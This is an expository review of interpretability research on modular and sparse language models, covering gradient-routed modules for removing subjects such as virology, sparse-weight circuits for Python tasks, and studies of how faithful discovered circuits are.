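Deleting the units at first hurt the model's performance on general text more than on virology. The units had evidently become important for much besides virology, probably because the masks restricted only what the model learned from the chosen words. The damage became specific to virology only after the model had recovered on other text, so the deletion alone would have been a poor test of what the units did.

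After the repair, the loss was also higher on virology words the researchers had not chosen. They call this effect absorption. Once some units specialise in a subject, they also help with related text, which leaves less for other units to learn.

### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic developed this approach further in order to control who can use dangerous knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to the feed-forward part of every layer. The layer's output is

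$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core network, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. When the model trains on virology, for example, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes on as well, so that the core works with or without it. To remove a subject after training, the developers delete its module from all the layers.

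Roland and colleagues score a model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. A small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on average on topics whose modules were on. Models trained from scratch without the other sensitive topics scored 0.96, but each combination of topics needed its own training run. On one topic whose module was off, the score was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of models never trained on it.

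The method also worked for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. When half the training data had no labels, removed subjects scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which let the unlabelled examples through. The researchers turned on all the modules for unlabelled text, and they suggest that absorption drew most of the sensitive knowledge into the right module. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

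### Why a module's location does not show its steps

Deleting one of these modules removes most of the model's knowledge of a subject and leaves general performance nearly intact, which meets a demanding test of necessity. Researchers also don't have to work out which modules match across layers, because they decide the matches in advance. In a model with 24 layers, the virology module would have 24 pieces, which form 276 pairs, few enough that researchers could test every possible link.

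A module's pieces need not form a chain. Suppose a model has to name the enzyme that copies HIV's RNA into DNA. The module's piece in layer 5 might identify HIV as a retrovirus, and the piece in layer 12 might use that to supply the enzyme's name. Or the piece in layer 12 might supply the name on its own, while the others handle different questions. Deleting the whole module would make the model fail in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them with path patching, which would alter only what the piece in layer 5 passes to the one in layer 12.

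The core also complicates this, because it is always on and its attention is the only way to move information between tokens. Part of the computation could leave the module in layer 5, pass through the core for several layers and return in layer 12. Even models never trained on a topic could score around 0.65 on it, so general knowledge of language provides much of what a model needs for a sensitive subject. A full circuit for the question about HIV would probably run through both the module and the core.

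The training also does not encourage the module to work in clear steps. Roland and colleagues point out that their method controls only which parameters learn from which data and does not constrain the representations inside each part. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had 640 units in every layer, a tenth as many as the core, but those units can mix features as freely as the units of an ordinary network.

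## Circuits in models trained with sparse connections

Gao and colleagues trained language models whose units have so few connections that researchers can follow each connection individually, then searched for the circuit the model uses for each task. Unlike Roland and colleagues, they did not set any modules in advance.

### Keeping few weights and pruning to a task

The models are transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They begin with all the weights and tighten the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 survives. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations. Each unit can therefore read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard to spread one concept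 across many units.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they decide for every node whether to keep it. A node is a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. If $x_i$ is a node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over ordinary code, the search replaces the activation and minimizes a combined cost:

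$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,\qquad \text{cost}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the circuit includes the node and 0 otherwise. A node outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, so it carries no information about the input. The second term of the objective adds a penalty for each node kept. Because $m_i$ cannot change gradually between 0 and 1, the search adjusts a continuous score for each node and keeps the nodes with positive scores. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

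The circuits of a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap could come from measuring circuits by their connections, since almost any two nodes in neighbouring parts of a dense model are connected. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image transformer after training and then retrained the rest. The circuits for individual classes then contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but slightly more nodes, so the choice of measure can determine whether a circuit appears simpler. The weights had also become more modular, so neither sparse nor modular weights guarantee a simpler computation.

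Sparsity during training seems to have a larger effect. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on simple English stories and counted the nodes in each circuit. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other two.

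### How the string-closing circuit works

The first step takes place in the feed-forward part of layer 0, the first layer. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The second step takes place in layer 10, where one attention head brings this information to the end of the string. The head's output at the last token is

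$$o=\sum_t \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}\,v_t$$

The key $k_t$ determines how much attention token $t$ receives, and the head copies the value $v_t$ from that token. The query $q$ comes from the last token. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value.

For example, suppose $qk_t$ is 5 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for ten other tokens. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the quotation mark gets 148/158, or 94%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the head's output is +0.94 or −0.94. The model then closes the string with the matching mark.

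The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it uses none of the nine layers in between. The residual stream carries the information through those layers to the attention head.

The description treats the query as constant, which is a slight simplification. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value for all the code in the training distribution. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss.

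### Circuits with a link between attention heads

The model also has to close each list with the right number of brackets, either one or two. An attention head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. It becomes active only if the average is high enough, and it then makes the model write two closing brackets.

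The researchers tested a prediction of this explanation. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. If the threshold is 0.15, the model should close a long nested list incorrectly. It did, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets. These results are good evidence for the link because they come from the full model on inputs that were not used in the search.

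The short circuit omits a head in layer 3 that repeats much of the work of the one in layer 2. The researchers removed it and strengthened the layer 2 signal to compensate. To justify this, they showed that replacing the layer 3 signal with a multiple of the layer 2 signal did less than a fifth as much damage as deleting the layer 3 signal.

A third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its value. Later, a head in layer 6 uses that name to find the token and copy the value, so it depends on the layer 4 head. Gao and colleagues are less certain of this account, which they based on inspecting the circuit.

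### Whether the circuits belong to the full model

The circuits passed Gao and colleagues' tests of sufficiency and necessity. To test sufficiency, the researchers fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, which they acknowledge is lenient. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test in which each outside node can take any value it has on ordinary code.

Drori found that a search of this kind can produce circuits that the full model does not use. In one experiment, the pruned model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a rule with no basis in the training text. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Removing nodes changes the balance among those that remain, and a search with thousands of nodes to choose from can use this to create a new mechanism.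 Some nodes changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

Another experiment used sentences about two people, in which the right pronoun matched the first person's gender. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81% on average, so it must have relied mainly on the first person's name.

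These failures may be worse than those in Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero. Setting them to their average values instead required around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task, but Drori thinks it might have produced more faithful circuits. A reply to Drori's post suggests switching off random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination of them. This criticism applies least to the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted new errors in the full model.

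### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a researcher-day, including time spent removing unnecessary nodes by hand. Training is a bigger obstacle, because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one. This is partly because current chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up.

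Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. However, the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes as a challenge in November 2026. The researchers do not expect to train leading models with sparse connections.

One alternative is to train a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. In a four-layer pair, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This suggests the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways, though the researchers call the results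 preliminary.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of a finished model as the product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$, instead of training a sparse model from scratch. This creates new intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the nonzero weights. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model trained with the same number of nonzero weights, with losses of 3.44 and 3.45, but needed less than 1% as much training text.

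The circuits from the two methods were about equally good on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit found by Yan and colleagues did harm, while removing the sparsely trained model's circuit did almost none. Their method needs far fewer resources to obtain sparse parts, but it provides less evidence about links between units in different layers. One of their diagrams shows units in layers 6, 8 and 10 that contribute to comparing numbers, but its arrows show what each unit reads and writes within its own layer, not measured effects of one unit on another.

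### Models with few active neurons

Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once and leaves the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect a token. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy when the neuron would be active, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss.

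In one example, the model reads that Jack was hungry and went looking for "something to", and gives "eat" a 98% probability of coming next. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons, spread over the five layers, that could reproduce 95% of that probability with all other feed-forward neurons off. Early neurons respond to particular words and to hunger, and later ones make verbs, and then "eat", more likely. Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely. With the 11 neurons off and the rest on, the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 20%, so the circuit is important but not the only route to the answer.

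They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% target, and the median size was 12. Small circuits are common in this model, but each one explains a single prediction, while Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work across a whole task. The search also left all the attention heads on. Attention has to bring information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence, and a list of feed-forward neurons does not explain how.

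Two other sparse designs make individual layers easier to read. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its nonlinear function. Once the router has chosen the neurons for a token, the layer's effect is a sum of simple linear steps. Schug calls each selected group a circuit, but it belongs to a single layer. Groups for names and pronouns were similar to one another, as were those for different forms of "to be". Schug also swapped these selections, in single layers and in all four layers at once, and found that they affect factual recall. The swaps don't show whether the group in layer 3 depends on the one in layer 2.

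The design could make such links easier to study, because the virtual weight between two of these linear neurons is a single number. Researchers would still have to account for attention, normalization between layers, and how the earlier neuron affects which later neurons the router selects.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) let every expert read the whole residual stream but write to only one of its 768 coordinates, so experts in the same layer cannot overwrite each other. In a 19-layer model, descriptions of these coordinates were more specific than in a dense or a standard mixture-of-experts model. The researchers traced four coordinates that support the word "degrees" after "A right angle is 90". Copying the values of seven coordinates from that prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the model's next word from "sides" to "degrees".

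The separation holds only within a layer. Expert 5 in layer 3 and expert 5 in layer 7 add to the same coordinate, and attention can mix coordinates between those layers. Copying values shows how they affect the output, but to establish a link between layers, researchers would have to change a coordinate in one layer and check which later experts respond.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Special training may not be necessary to get small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Many earlier comparisons had used the outputs of feed-forward networks, which mix contributions from all the neurons in a layer. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were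 enough for the model to make a verb agree with its subject, and removing them almost eliminated its preference for the right form.

The connections are less sparse. When Arora and colleagues removed the weakest connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. The string-closing circuit has only nine connections, although the tasks and measures differ. An ordinary model may therefore perform a task with few neurons but have far too many connections for a person to follow.

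They also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This fits a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Changing any of the six groups except "state" altered the model's answer.

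Ameisen and colleagues tested links between features more directly. Their graphs predict how strongly each feature influences later ones. To check these predictions, they removed earlier features and measured the change in later ones. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean both ranked the effects in the same order. This is some of the best evidence for links between features in ordinary language models, and it does not depend on modular training.

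However, the graphs describe an auxiliary model that imitates the original, and differences between the two grow considerably over several layers. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so when a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied "B" from the correct option but not how it recognized that option as correct.

The auxiliary model may also hide chains of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, on a small logical task with a known solution, this kind of auxiliary model can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. Its outputs are still correct, but a researcher would see parallel routes where the original model has a chain.

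### What modules would add

Modules could provide the larger units that these methods lack. Arora and colleagues think their circuits are too large for people to interpret easily and call for a principled way to group neurons. Gao and colleagues expect even sparse models to have enormous circuits for complex behaviours.

Fixing the parts before choosing a task would also reduce the risk of finding circuits like the one Drori found for the nonsense rule. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, but only 3,375 ways to choose a set of modules from three layers with four modules each. With so few candidates, a search is much less likely to find a combination that happens to perform a task the full model never learned.

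Sparse training also fixes some parts in advance, the individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo most of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere had to undo little. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation, and knowing when a weight matters does not show which chain it belongs to.

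Modules would be too coarse to isolate the smallest circuits. The string-closing circuit uses two neurons in the first layer, so a module of 128 neurons would contain at least 126 that it does not need. Its main components are already shared to some extent, since the circuit uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Switching off a whole module to test this circuit could disrupt many unrelated tasks.

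The two approaches could be combined. Gao and colleagues are interested in mixtures of experts with sparse weights, in which the experts would be large units with few connections to trace between them. It would take less compute to start by grouping the units of an existing sparse model by their connections, without using any task, and then checking whether the circuits for the 20 Python tasks stay within a few groups. If they do, the groups could serve as modules, and researchers could test the links between them on tasks not used to find the circuits.
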